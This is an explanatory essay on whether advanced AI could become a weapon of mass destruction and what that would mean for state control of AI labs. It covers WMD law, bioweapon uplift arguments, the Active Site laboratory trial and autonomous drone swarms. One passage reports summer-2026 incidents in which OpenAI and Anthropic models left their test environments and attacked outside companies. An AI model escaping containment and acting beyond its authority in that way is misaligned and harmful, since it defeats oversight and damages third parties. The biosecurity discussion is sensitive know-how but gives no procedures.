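# Whether Advanced AI Will Become a Weapon of Mass Destruction, and What That Belief Implies for Government Control of AI Labs

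## What it means to call AI a weapon of mass destruction

Governments usually use "weapons of mass destruction" (WMD) to mean nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. Some people who build or study artificial intelligence expect the most capable AI systems to become as dangerous as these weapons. Many of them infer that governments will not leave such systems to the private companies that now develop them, known as AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and concludes that the state must take the companies over. The term "weapon of mass destruction" has a fixed meaning in diplomacy and another in American criminal law, and people who apply it to AI use it to describe at least four different fears.

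### The official definitions

The United Nations definition dates from 12 August 1948. The UN Commission for Conventional Armaments had to settle which weapons it was responsible for, since a separate Atomic Energy Commission was already dealing with the atomic bomb (*Résolutions adoptées par la Commission des armements de type classique*, 1948). The US delegation proposed a definition to divide the work between them. The Soviet delegation objected that the division was artificial and would deadlock the talks.

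The Commission's definition covers atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, and lethal chemical and biological weapons. It also covers future weapons with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or of the other weapons on the list. The General Assembly affirmed this definition in 1977, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, from the UN's disarmament centre for Asia and the Pacific (UNRCPD).

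Software is not on the list. AI could qualify only under the clause on future weapons, which requires that the thing be a weapon and that its destructive effect match that of the weapons already named. A general AI model, which most people use to write letters or fix computer code, is not obviously a weapon, and no AI system has yet shown a destructive effect on that scale.

States have tried before to name new weapons that the clause covers, with little success. *New Types and Systems of WMD* (Jerzy Zaleski, 2011), a history of the talks by a former UN disarmament official, describes how the Soviet Union pressed from 1975 for a general ban on new types of WMD. It proposed including infrasound weapons that would damage internal organs and genetic weapons that would affect heredity. Western states refused to ban unspecified future weapons and wanted a separate, verifiable agreement for each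 identifiable weapon. During the talks, Sweden suggested that a treaty on radiological weapons might cover particle beams, and the Netherlands answered that such beams fell outside the 1948 definition. If governments follow that precedent, fear of what AI may become will not be enough to bring it under the definition, because they will want to see a particular weapon first.

American criminal law is more closed. Section 2332a of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Use of weapons of mass destruction* (2020), makes it a crime to use such a weapon without lawful authority, or to threaten, attempt or conspire to use one. The penalty runs up to life in prison, or death if anyone dies. The section recognises four kinds of weapon:

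- destructive devices, which a law firm's summary, Combs Waterkotte's *Use of weapons of mass destruction*, explains as things such as bombs or explosives;
- weapons meant to kill or seriously injure through toxic chemicals;
- weapons involving a biological agent, toxin or vector;
- weapons designed to release radiation at a level dangerous to human life.

The summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §178* explains that "vector" here means a living organism or a molecule that carries an agent to its host, not what it means in computing. None of the four kinds covers computer code.

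The American test therefore depends on how a weapon works, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. One home-made bomb can qualify, but a program that shut down every hospital in the country would not, however many patients died. If a person used an AI model to help make a nerve agent for an attack, the model would be a tool, like the glassware, and the person would face this charge because of the nerve agent.

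Politicians can apply the label more broadly than the statute does. On 15 December 2025 President Trump designated illicit fentanyl and its core precursor chemicals as WMD by executive order. *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), the order as published in the Federal Register, directs the Attorney General to pursue prosecutions and heavier sentences. It also directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to use intelligence on WMD and proliferation against smuggling networks, and calls for a decision on whether the threat warrants military resources for law enforcement. Human Rights Watch warned in *Trump Labels Fentanyl ‘Weapon of Mass Destruction’* (2025) that this could lead to militarized policing and abusive military action. A president could try to designate AI in the same way. However, the fentanyl order's stated ground was that the drug is "closer to a chemical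 weapon than a narcotic", and neither list has a category that is similarly close to AI.

The UN has so far treated AI as a danger to the safe control of weapons of mass destruction, rather than as such a weapon itself. *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, a press release from the 2025 session, reports a new resolution on the risks of building AI into the command, control and communications of nuclear weapons. The Assembly's disarmament committee had approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, from the Arms Control Association, lists both countries among the opponents.

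### Frontier models, weights, uplift and safeguards

A frontier model is a general AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, so a model that qualifies one year may be ordinary the next. Some writers include danger in the definition. Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, defines frontier AI partly by the dangerous capabilities it could have. Defining it by capability alone is more useful here because that leaves open how dangerous these models are.

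Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers without the developer's permission, and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while others guard them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, treats a stolen model as a form of proliferation and argues that states should protect weights much as they protect other sensitive information about WMD.

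Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI model than with only the other tools they have. In an invented example, 10 of 100 beginners complete a laboratory step with a search engine and textbooks, and 15 of 100 similar beginners complete it when they also have a model. The uplift is five percentage points. The comparison group matters because a model can give a correct and alarming answer that people could also have found in any library.

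Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that keep a model's dangerous abilities from its users. Testing a model with its safeguards on shows what an ordinary customer could get from it, while testing with them off comes closer to showing what the developer's own staff, or a thief with the weights, could get.

### Four claims under one phrase

Hendrycks and his co-authors divide the security threat from AI among rival states, rogue actors such as terrorists, and AI systems that escape human control. The rogue actors they describe might build a bioweapon or attack a power grid. Those two cases should be treated separately because only the bioweapon is a weapon in the traditional sense, which makes four claims in total.

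One meaning is that AI helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The WMD is then the pathogen or the gas, which both official definitions already cover. The most relevant evidence is whether AI helps people who resemble plausible attackers with the steps that currently defeat them (called "uplift"). A controlled trial, in which researchers randomly give a model to some participants and not others, is much stronger evidence than a model's score on a virology exam, because someone who knows which reagent to use may still be unable to grow a virus or turn it into a working weapon. A trial that finds no uplift is also informative, but only about the models and people it tested.

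People might also use AI itself to do mass damage, most plausibly by attacking the computer systems behind power, water or hospitals. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a cyberweapon that could suddenly and comprehensively destroy a state's critical infrastructure. They class even this as "subnuclear" because it would leave the victim's nuclear deterrent intact. For AI to count as a weapon of mass destruction in this way, it would have to carry out an entire attack against real, defended systems, and the damage would have to approach that of the older weapons. A model that breaks into a simulated network gives evidence on the first condition. No test of the model can settle the second, because whether a blackout would last days or months, and how many people would die in it, depends on grids and hospitals.

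In the third claim, an AI system does damage on that scale without anyone telling it to. Evidence for this must show that AI systems tend to take harmful actions nobody asked for, that they can do enormous harm, and that the people in charge would fail to stop them in time. In *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, points to incidents in summer 2026 in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and attacked outside companies. He sees these incidents as the moment reality caught up with theory. They bear on the tendency to take harmful actions, but they caused nothing close to mass destruction, so the rest of the claim needs other evidence.

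Last, AI might give one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in military or technological power that rivals cannot resist or offset. Hendrycks and colleagues call the extreme case a "strategic monopoly". They suggest that AI could help find submarines in the open ocean or locate mobile missile launchers, or make possible a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. Any of these would weaken the threat of a second strike, on which nuclear deterrence rests. Evidence for such an advantage would include a wide and lasting gap between the leading country's models and its rivals', proof that AI greatly speeds up weapons research, and tests of the particular military capability. Effective countermeasures by rivals would be evidence against it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to sabotage a project that came close, and if they are right the advantage may never arrive. This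 is the loosest use of "weapon of mass destruction", since a state could dominate its rivals in this way without destroying anything.

Evidence for one of these claims does not support the others. If beginners in a trial culture a virus more quickly with AI, a government can't infer from that whether the model would attack a company unprompted.

### The scale of government intervention

"Government control" covers just as wide a range. The steps below run roughly from lightest to heaviest, each with an example. Some examples come from outside AI, and some are only proposals.

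- Voluntary agreement: six AI and chip companies signed a non-binding "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House on 29 September 2026, as an opinion piece in Common Dreams, *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, recounts with some scorn.
- Testing: drug companies may not sell a medicine until it has passed controlled trials.
- Licensing: under a US rule of January 2026, covered sales of AI chips to China need case-by-case approval and a share of the proceeds goes to the government, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*.
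- Compelled service: the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a US president require companies to fill defence orders ahead of other customers.
- Shareholding: the US government took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and Mint also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a 5% public stake in the leading AI companies.
- Ownership: Congress turned down Henry Ford's bid for the government's plants at Muscle Shoals in Tennessee Valley country, and a public body, the Tennessee Valley Authority, later expanded state control of power there, a precedent that Sung-jae Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, wants to revive.
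- Prohibition: Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds, as reported in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

The order is only rough, because a tenth of a company's shares may give a government less say over a model's release than the power to refuse a licence. A "golden share", which Kim mentions, carries a veto over some decisions and may give a government more control than a large ordinary holding. In the strict sense, nationalization means that the state takes ownership of a company or its assets. In soft nationalization, private owners remain, but the state gains control over the company's decisions through contracts, licences, security rules or shareholdings. A prediction that governments "will take control" could therefore come true through soft nationalization even if no company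 is nationalized in the strict sense.

### The two-step inference

Daalder makes the argument in full. States do not let private companies build, own or sell nuclear weapons, and the people who build AI describe a danger of that order. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for example, has likened the most powerful systems to weaponizable nuclear material. Daalder concludes that the state should both control and own AI, and floats the idea that the European Union might buy Anthropic. Ackerman argues for nationalization in fewer steps. Both say what governments should do, while the technology analyst Ben Thompson has used similar reasoning to predict what they will do.

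As a prediction, the claim is that AI will reach the level of a WMD and that governments will therefore take control of it. The evidence for the first step comes from laboratories, capability tests and incidents. The second is about how states behave, so the useful evidence is history, law, what governments have already done, and forecasts of what they will do next. Daalder's own essay shows why the second step is not automatic. He complains that AI remains almost entirely unregulated even though its builders have publicly warned about it, and he blames fear of falling behind, above all the US government's fear that China will not hold back.

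Officials' beliefs about the danger of AI matter as much here as the actual danger. The fentanyl order directed agencies to respond to the drug in new ways, although the drug itself had not changed. A government could likewise act on an exaggerated fear of AI or ignore a well-founded one.

The nuclear comparison also serves a different purpose in each step. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collected the standard objections to the comparison: AI is a general-purpose technology, it is digital and hard to detect, and private companies play a large part in developing it. These objections mostly concern whether a state could control AI the way it controls uranium, not how dangerous AI could become. Hendrycks and colleagues think advanced chips could serve as the scarce material to control. If they are wrong, a government could be fully convinced of the danger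 and still have no good way to act on it.

Both steps must hold, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who sees a 60% chance that AI reaches that level, and a 60% chance of state ownership if it does, should put the chance of both at 36%. Governments may also step in for reasons unrelated to mass destruction. The United States took its stake in Intel to support domestic chipmaking, protect national security and earn taxpayers a return.

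## Arguments for and against AI reaching that level

The claim that AI will become as destructive as a nuclear or biological weapon is a forecast, and much of the case for it rests on argument rather than measurement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes one of the most developed arguments, about biological weapons, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay he posted on his personal blog on 26 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

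### Ability and motive

In this part of the essay Amodei assumes that AI systems do what their users ask, and that anyone can rent one as good as the best human experts. Laid out as premises, his argument runs like this:

1. Killing a very large number of people takes both the wish to do it and the ability.
2. For biological weapons, only a small number of highly trained people have the ability.
3. Those people seldom have the wish, because someone with a doctorate in molecular biology usually has a promising career, a disciplined character and a lot to lose.
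4. A capable enough model could guide a person of average skill through the whole process over weeks or months, correcting mistakes along the way, much as technical support staff talk a customer through a repair.
5. Some of the people who gain the ability this way will have the wish, and sooner or later one of them will act on it.
6. Safeguards and public-health defences will not reliably stop every attempt.

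He concludes that there is a serious risk of a major attack, with casualties potentially in the millions, unless companies and governments take strong measures. His reasoning applies to any field where mass killing now takes rare skill, but biology worries him most by far. He gives cyberattacks less space because they are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

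Amodei relies on history to support the link between skill and restraint. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001. The cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 14 people. None of them used a contagious agent, which Amodei attributes to a lack of ability. The cases fit his account, but they are few, and they provide little evidence about how many unskilled people would attempt something similar if they could.

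Amodei thinks the best objection lies in the gap between being able to carry out a biological attack with AI and actually doing it. Such an attack may infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and does not suit the military fantasies of many violent people. It might also take months of patient work, which most disturbed individuals could not sustain even with an AI model's guidance. Amodei accepts all this and says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he replies that motives change, that organised terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers do have patience, and that even a very rare motive could lead to an attack if it appears once.

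Amodei's comparison of AI with nuclear material comes from a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He writes that the best comparison for now is with cars, aircraft and medicines, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He therefore wants mandatory testing by outside parties and a government power to block releases, on the model of the US Federal Aviation Administration. He adds that the most powerful systems may at some point, "perhaps relatively soon", look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and threaten humanity as a whole. He thinks that might call for more aggressive rules, but he advises against designing them yet. Daalder, who cites the comparison in his case for state ownership, draws a much stronger conclusion from it than Amodei does.

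### A worked example

The ability-and-motive argument comes down to a multiplication:

*successful attacks per year = people able to attack × share of them who try in a given year × chance that an attempt succeeds*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people have the skill to attempt a large biological attack, that one in a million of them tries each year, and that one attempt in ten succeeds. That gives 0.001 successful attacks per year, or one every thousand years on average. If AI increased the number of people with the skill and the other two numbers stayed the same, the expected number of successful attacks would rise in proportion.

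| People able to attack | Successful attacks per year | Average wait | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 years | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 100 years | about 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 10 years | 63% |

(The last column assumes that attacks happen independently of one another and at a steady rate.)

A remote danger becomes likely even though nobody has become more violent. But this result depends on assuming that the 990,000 newcomers are just like the 10,000 experts, and they would probably differ in both their willingness to attack and their chance of success.

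If Amodei is right that skilled people are unusually reluctant to kill, the table understates the danger. Newcomers ten times as willing as the experts would add almost one successful attack a year. But a beginner with an AI model may fail far more often than a trained virologist. If a newcomer's attempt had a one in 10,000 chance of success, instead of one in ten, a million able people would carry out barely more successful attacks than the original 10,000. Even a tenth of the experts' success rate would make attacks about eleven times as frequent. The argument therefore doesn't require AI to turn beginners into experts, but it does require AI to give them a meaningful fraction of the experts' success rate.

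The effect Amodei reports is smaller than the one in the table. He says that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements showed models perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Tripling the chance of success for the original 10,000 people would shorten the average wait from 1,000 years to about 333. That is a real increase in risk, but much smaller than the hundredfold increase from giving a million people the ability.

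The formula also assumes that every successful attack counts equally, whether it kills 14 people or a million. "People able to attack" means people who can reach a model that will help them, so their number depends on safeguards as well as on capability. Anthropic runs a separate filter that blocks answers about biological weapons, and Amodei says that for some models it makes up close to 5% of the cost of running them. He worries that competitors will save money by doing without one. People who run a model from published weights can do so without such a filter.

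### Whether knowledge is what stops attackers

Many sceptics doubt that AI can make anyone capable of such an attack, because they think information is not what attackers lack. According to Amodei, sceptics said in 2023 that everything a model knew about biological weapons was already on Google. When models began to give information that a search engine did not, he says, sceptics replied that models could help with theory but not with obtaining a weapon. Informed by his own company's tests, he now believes that models without safeguards are approaching the point where they could help someone with a science or engineering degree, but no training in biology, through the whole process.

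The objection is very strong for nuclear weapons, because a model can explain physics but cannot supply plutonium or enriched uranium, and nobody makes either at home. Materials would not stop a biological attacker in the same way. Companies make DNA to order, and US federal law does not require them to screen those orders for pathogens. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, though a sequence is still a long way from a working weapon.

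The case of Aum Shinrikyo is hard to interpret because descriptions of the cult's skill differ. Amodei calls it a skilled organisation. Hendrycks and colleagues, who make a similar argument about terrorism in *Superintelligence Strategy*, say it had limited expertise and infer that a similar group with AI could do far worse. If the cult was skilled, something other than a lack of skill kept it from mass killing. If it was unskilled, a chemical attack took less expertise than they assume. Either way, the case doesn't show how many more people the cult would have killed with better advice.

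### Whether defenders get the same help

Hospitals, vaccine makers and security teams can use AI too if attackers have it, but how much it helps them depends on how quickly they can act on what they learn. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be fairly resilient. Finding flaws faster does not help much in power and water systems, which often run for years or even decades with known flaws because operators can't interrupt service to install a fix or because the company that wrote the software has gone out of business.

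Defending against biological attacks is harder still, because a pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it, develop a vaccine or treatment, and deliver it to very large numbers of people. Amodei hopes for progress in early detection, air purification, protective equipment and rapid vaccines, but he expects the attacker's advantage to last for some time. He is more hopeful about computer security, provided that people invest in it. The objection is therefore strongest for well-maintained software, where an attack is least likely to kill on the scale of a WMD.

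### Automated research and a decisive advantage

AI might also invent new weapons rather than help people copy old ones. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Once AI surpasses the best human scientists, he argues, a country could run billions of automated researchers day and night. If it set them to work on weapons, it could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. A lead of a year or two in AI would then become a lead of decades in weapons. He expects new weapons of mass destruction with "thousandfold increases in destructive power".

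He cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that such a lead would be decisive. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in. The American-led coalition, which he estimates was 20 to 30 years ahead in sensors, guided weapons and aircraft, won the ground war in 100 hours. By his count, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

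Hendrycks and colleagues explain how AI progress could become so fast by imagining 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. On paper, that equals a million researchers. They assume an overall speed-up of only ten times, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year. The improved systems could then design their own successors. Amodei makes a similar argument with 100 million AI "geniuses", of whom 10 million might work on weapons research and another 10 million on making drones. He suggests that a country three years behind in AI could resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

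"Mirror" bacteria are one example of a biological weapon that nobody can yet make. Ordinary life is built from molecules with a particular handedness, and mirror bacteria would be built from the opposite forms. Scientists have warned that they might resist immune defences and everything else that normally breaks organisms down. Amodei cites a 2024 report that judged such bacteria plausible within "one to few decades". He thinks an AI far more capable than today's might make them possible much sooner.

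Aschenbrenner goes further, claiming that the leading country could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they were used. The Gulf War doesn't show that this is possible, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. An attacker would have to find and disable almost every missile and submarine at once, since a single surviving submarine could destroy several cities. Aschenbrenner imagines better sensors, swarms of mouse-sized drones that sabotage launchers, and thousands of interceptors built in robot factories. Hendrycks and colleagues take a similar possibility seriously, but they also note that the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American attempt to build a shield against Soviet missiles, cost a great deal and never came close to an impenetrable defence. Amodei says only that he isn't sure the nuclear deterrent would hold, and that the stakes are too high to rely on it.

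The lead may not last. Aschenbrenner warns that China could steal an American lab's methods, or even the weights of its best model. Hatz's review of the nuclear analogy reports a similar lesson that the philosopher Toby Ord drew from the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated despite strict secrecy. Ord expects that even with security that strict, the key ideas in AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. Aschenbrenner answers that a lead of a few months might be enough at the fastest rates of progress. His conclusion therefore depends on an extremely rapid take-off as well as on secrecy.

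New weapons must also be built after they are designed. The coalition in 1991 had already built its aircraft and trained its crews. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build factories and more robots, which is a further forecast, and he concedes that there could be many frictions. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the writer Philipp Dubach compares the 2024 forecasts with what followed and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, which gives some reason for caution about the political parts of the argument. A decisive advantage is still possible, but it would require fast research, a lasting lead, rapid production and a way round nuclear deterrence. If any one of these were missing, the rival would be able to resist.

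### Cheap autonomous weapons

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, warns about lethal autonomous weapons, which find and attack people without further human intervention once launched. This danger does not require AI with superhuman scientific ability. Russell (2016), in *Robots in war*, argued that the weapons' scale matters most. A million autonomous weapons would need only a few people to acquire and program them, while a million Kalashnikov rifles need a million soldiers to carry them and something close to a whole state to feed, train and supply those soldiers.

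*Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2022 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes a flying drone that could be smaller than a tin of shoe polish and carry three grams of explosive, enough to kill one person at close range. A standard shipping container might hold a million of them. Their explosive would weigh only three tonnes in total, so the destruction would come almost entirely from accurate targeting. Someone could program the drones to kill only men of a certain age in a city, or members of one ethnic group, and leave the buildings standing. An attacker could also escalate gradually from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing a line as obvious as the first use of a nuclear weapon.

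This concern does not extend to every military robot. Breaking Defense, a defence news site, distinguishes swarms from automated tanks because automation doesn't make a tank small or cheap enough for a government to hoard in secret or for terrorists to build in a garage. Russell told the site that there are far cheaper ways to flatten a city than using tanks that cost about $9 million each. Small drones might also be hard to trace, a problem he discussed with Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone swarms, in a 2021 podcast from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology.

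The parts of such a weapon exist, but the complete weapon has been slow to appear. Russell reports that a Turkish manufacturer sells the Kargu-2, a drone the size of a dinner plate that carries about three pounds of explosive, and that UN investigators described Kargu drones hunting retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. Those drones are much bigger than a tin of shoe polish because, according to an article published by the World Economic Forum (2022), the computing and power needed for full autonomy at the time required a drone roughly 50 centimetres across. Special-purpose chips could shrink it to a few centimetres. Nobody is known to have used anything like a million of these drones at once.

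Russell suggests that an attacker could compensate for unreliable drones by sending three instead of one. If each works 80% of the time and they fail independently, at least one will work more than 99% of the time. However, a closed door or a net would stop all three, so the calculation accounts for random faults but not defences. The attacker must also make or buy the drones, store them and bring them within range. This takes more support than "a few people" suggests, though still far less than an army needs.

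Of all the arguments, Russell's fits the official definition of a weapon of mass destruction most closely. A lethal drone is plainly a weapon, and a working swarm of a million might meet the UN's test of comparable destructive effect. Yet the argument gives little support to the idea that governments must take over AI labs, because a drone that recognises people can run on a small specialised chip without a frontier model, and its maker is likely to be an arms company. Russell discusses a treaty as the remedy. One compromise would ban weapons below a certain size and explosive payload but leave states free to build autonomous submarines and tanks. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 set a similar limit when it banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams.

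### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, dispute the view of AI behind most of these arguments. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously, but over decades and under human control. They expect the same of AI and see no need for drastic intervention to keep control of it. They distinguish progress in AI research from the building of useful products, and both from adoption, which is slow because organisations have to change how they work, and slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

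They also doubt that a developer can make a model safe in isolation, because the harm often depends on information the model doesn't have. For example, the same persuasive email may be used for advertising or fraud, so email filters and web browsers are better places to stop fraud than the model that wrote the text. If the same is true of other harms, controlling the labs would leave much of the problem unsolved.

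Hendrycks and colleagues reject the comparison between AI and electricity because it leaves out the danger to national security. They instead class AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, which also have peaceful uses. They are right on this narrow point, because a general technology can still include a specific and terrible ability, as chemistry does.

The more important disagreement is about speed. Slow adoption is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because armies would have to test, buy and learn to use whatever the automated scientists invented. It offers much less protection against an individual terrorist, who could use AI without having to change a large institution first. The terrorist would still face the practical difficulties of laboratory work, so for biological weapons the question is again whether AI can help beginners overcome them.

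### Whether AI labs gain from exaggeration

A company that warns its product could kill millions is also claiming that the product is extraordinarily powerful. That claim may impress investors and defence ministries, and it may justify rules that a rich company can afford to follow but a new rival cannot. Amodei, defending Anthropic's public support for AI regulation, notes that the company's valuation rose more than sixfold in the year that it spoke up. He means that speaking up did not hurt the company, but critics could take the same fact as a sign that it helped.

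Amodei says he has a duty to be open about the risks, and he rejects the view, which he considers common in the industry, that AI merely needs better marketing. His conduct gives some support to this. Fortune notes that he has warned about catastrophic risks for years, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, finds the January essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. Amodei also wants the government to have the power to block model releases, including Anthropic's own. Russell is a university professor whose argument concerns small drones, so a wish to promote chatbots can hardly explain it.

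A claim should get less weight when its source has a financial interest in it and no outsider has confirmed it, though the interest doesn't make the claim false. Anyone can examine the reasoning about ability and motive, but the claim that models double or triple the chance of success rests on a company's measurements of its own product, so it deserves more caution until others have repeated the work.

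### AI and nuclear weapons compared

Nearly all these arguments involve comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Hatz's 2025 review covers the main similarities and differences between the two, and five of them matter most here.

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce and radioactive | Advanced chips, which few companies can make but which give off no radiation |
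| Copying | Every bomb needs its own nuclear material | Anyone who has the weights can copy the model |
| Civilian use | Power stations, which are distinct from bombs | The same model can serve a student, a company or an attacker |
| Visibility | Inspectors can look for physical material and facilities | Software is easy to hide, but large data centres are not |
| Ownership | Governments controlled development early on | Private companies lead development |

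Of the differences between AI and nuclear weapons, the ease of copying AI most increases the danger. A thief who steals a model's weights can run as many copies as the available chips allow, whereas a stolen warhead is a single weapon. Hatz reports that Girish Sastry and colleagues, who studied chips as a point of control, see no direct nuclear parallel to the release of trained weights and warn that such a release could undermine controls on hardware. Chips matter a great deal for training a new model but less once a finished one is in circulation, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

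Researchers disagree about how much visibility limits control. Mauricio Baker, who studied nuclear treaty verification, is more optimistic than many of the others Hatz reviews. He argues that governments could make the problem about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms if they focused on chips and developed inspection methods in advance.

Civilian use makes restraint harder, because a country that gave up the most capable AI models would also lose their medical and commercial benefits. Countries that give up nuclear weapons can keep their nuclear power stations.

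Hiroshima had also demonstrated the atomic bomb's power by the time governments debated its control, whereas the case that AI is comparably dangerous still rests on arguments with disputed premises. Several writers Hatz reviews contrast the response to that attack with today's disagreement about the risks of AI. Ownership was simpler too, because the American government already held the bomb when its officials considered placing atomic energy under international control after 1945. A government that decided AI was equally dangerous would have to start with technology that someone else owns.

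## Experiments on biological and chemical weapons

Amodei's argument about biological weapons holds only if AI gives beginners a meaningful fraction of an expert's chance of success. Researchers can test part of this without anyone making a weapon, by comparing people who use AI models with people who don't. Most of these tests have used exam questions and written plans, but one large study took place in a laboratory. Models now outscore virologists on tests of laboratory knowledge. In the laboratory study, conducted in 2025, beginners who used AI models did about as well as beginners who only searched the web.

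### How an uplift trial works

Some researchers also use "uplift" for harmless improvements in what people do with AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers describe a trial by naming the AI system, the outcome they measure, the people they study and the alternative they compare the system with.

To test whether AI helps beginners make a biological weapon, researchers can recruit people with little training and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can also use AI models. Random assignment should spread talent and experience about evenly between the groups, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the AI.

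No ethics board would let volunteers make a dangerous pathogen, so the researchers pick harmless tasks that require similar skills. Before they see any data, they also choose a primary outcome, which is the result they will use to judge the trial. Otherwise they could measure 20 outcomes and report only one that happened to favour AI.

A null result, in which the groups with and without AI perform about equally well, doesn't show that AI makes no difference. If AI doubled the success rate from 5% to 10%, for example, a study with 75 people in each group would produce about four successes without AI and seven or eight with it, and luck could easily hide that gap. Researchers therefore report a 95% interval, which is roughly the range of effects that fit the data. A null result is evidence against effects outside that range, but those inside it remain possible.

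### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Earlier trials had ten participants or fewer. Active Site, a non-profit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Seventy-six could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally catch dangerous biology questions.

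Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they chose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. The primary outcome was completion of three core tasks: keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless stand-in virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

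Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nearly everyone in both groups failed, and a difference of one person is too small to show that either group was better.

Other measures slightly favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. When the team broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The models seem to have helped people start and get further, though they did not help more people finish.

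Because so few people finished, the primary result is consistent with the AI group having a true completion rate anywhere from about a quarter of the internet group's to 2.6 times as high. To get a more precise answer, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The low end would mean that AI cuts the chance of success by about a quarter, perhaps because bad advice wastes people's time. The model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little, but the team devised this analysis after the trial because completion rates were so low, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

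The trial is therefore weak evidence against a moderate effect. The team calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is much stronger evidence against the large effects that many people expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result in advance: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions.

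| | Completion with internet only | Completion with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters (median forecast) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate predictions, even though they know the work best. They overestimated how well beginners would do even without AI, perhaps because the work has become routine to them.

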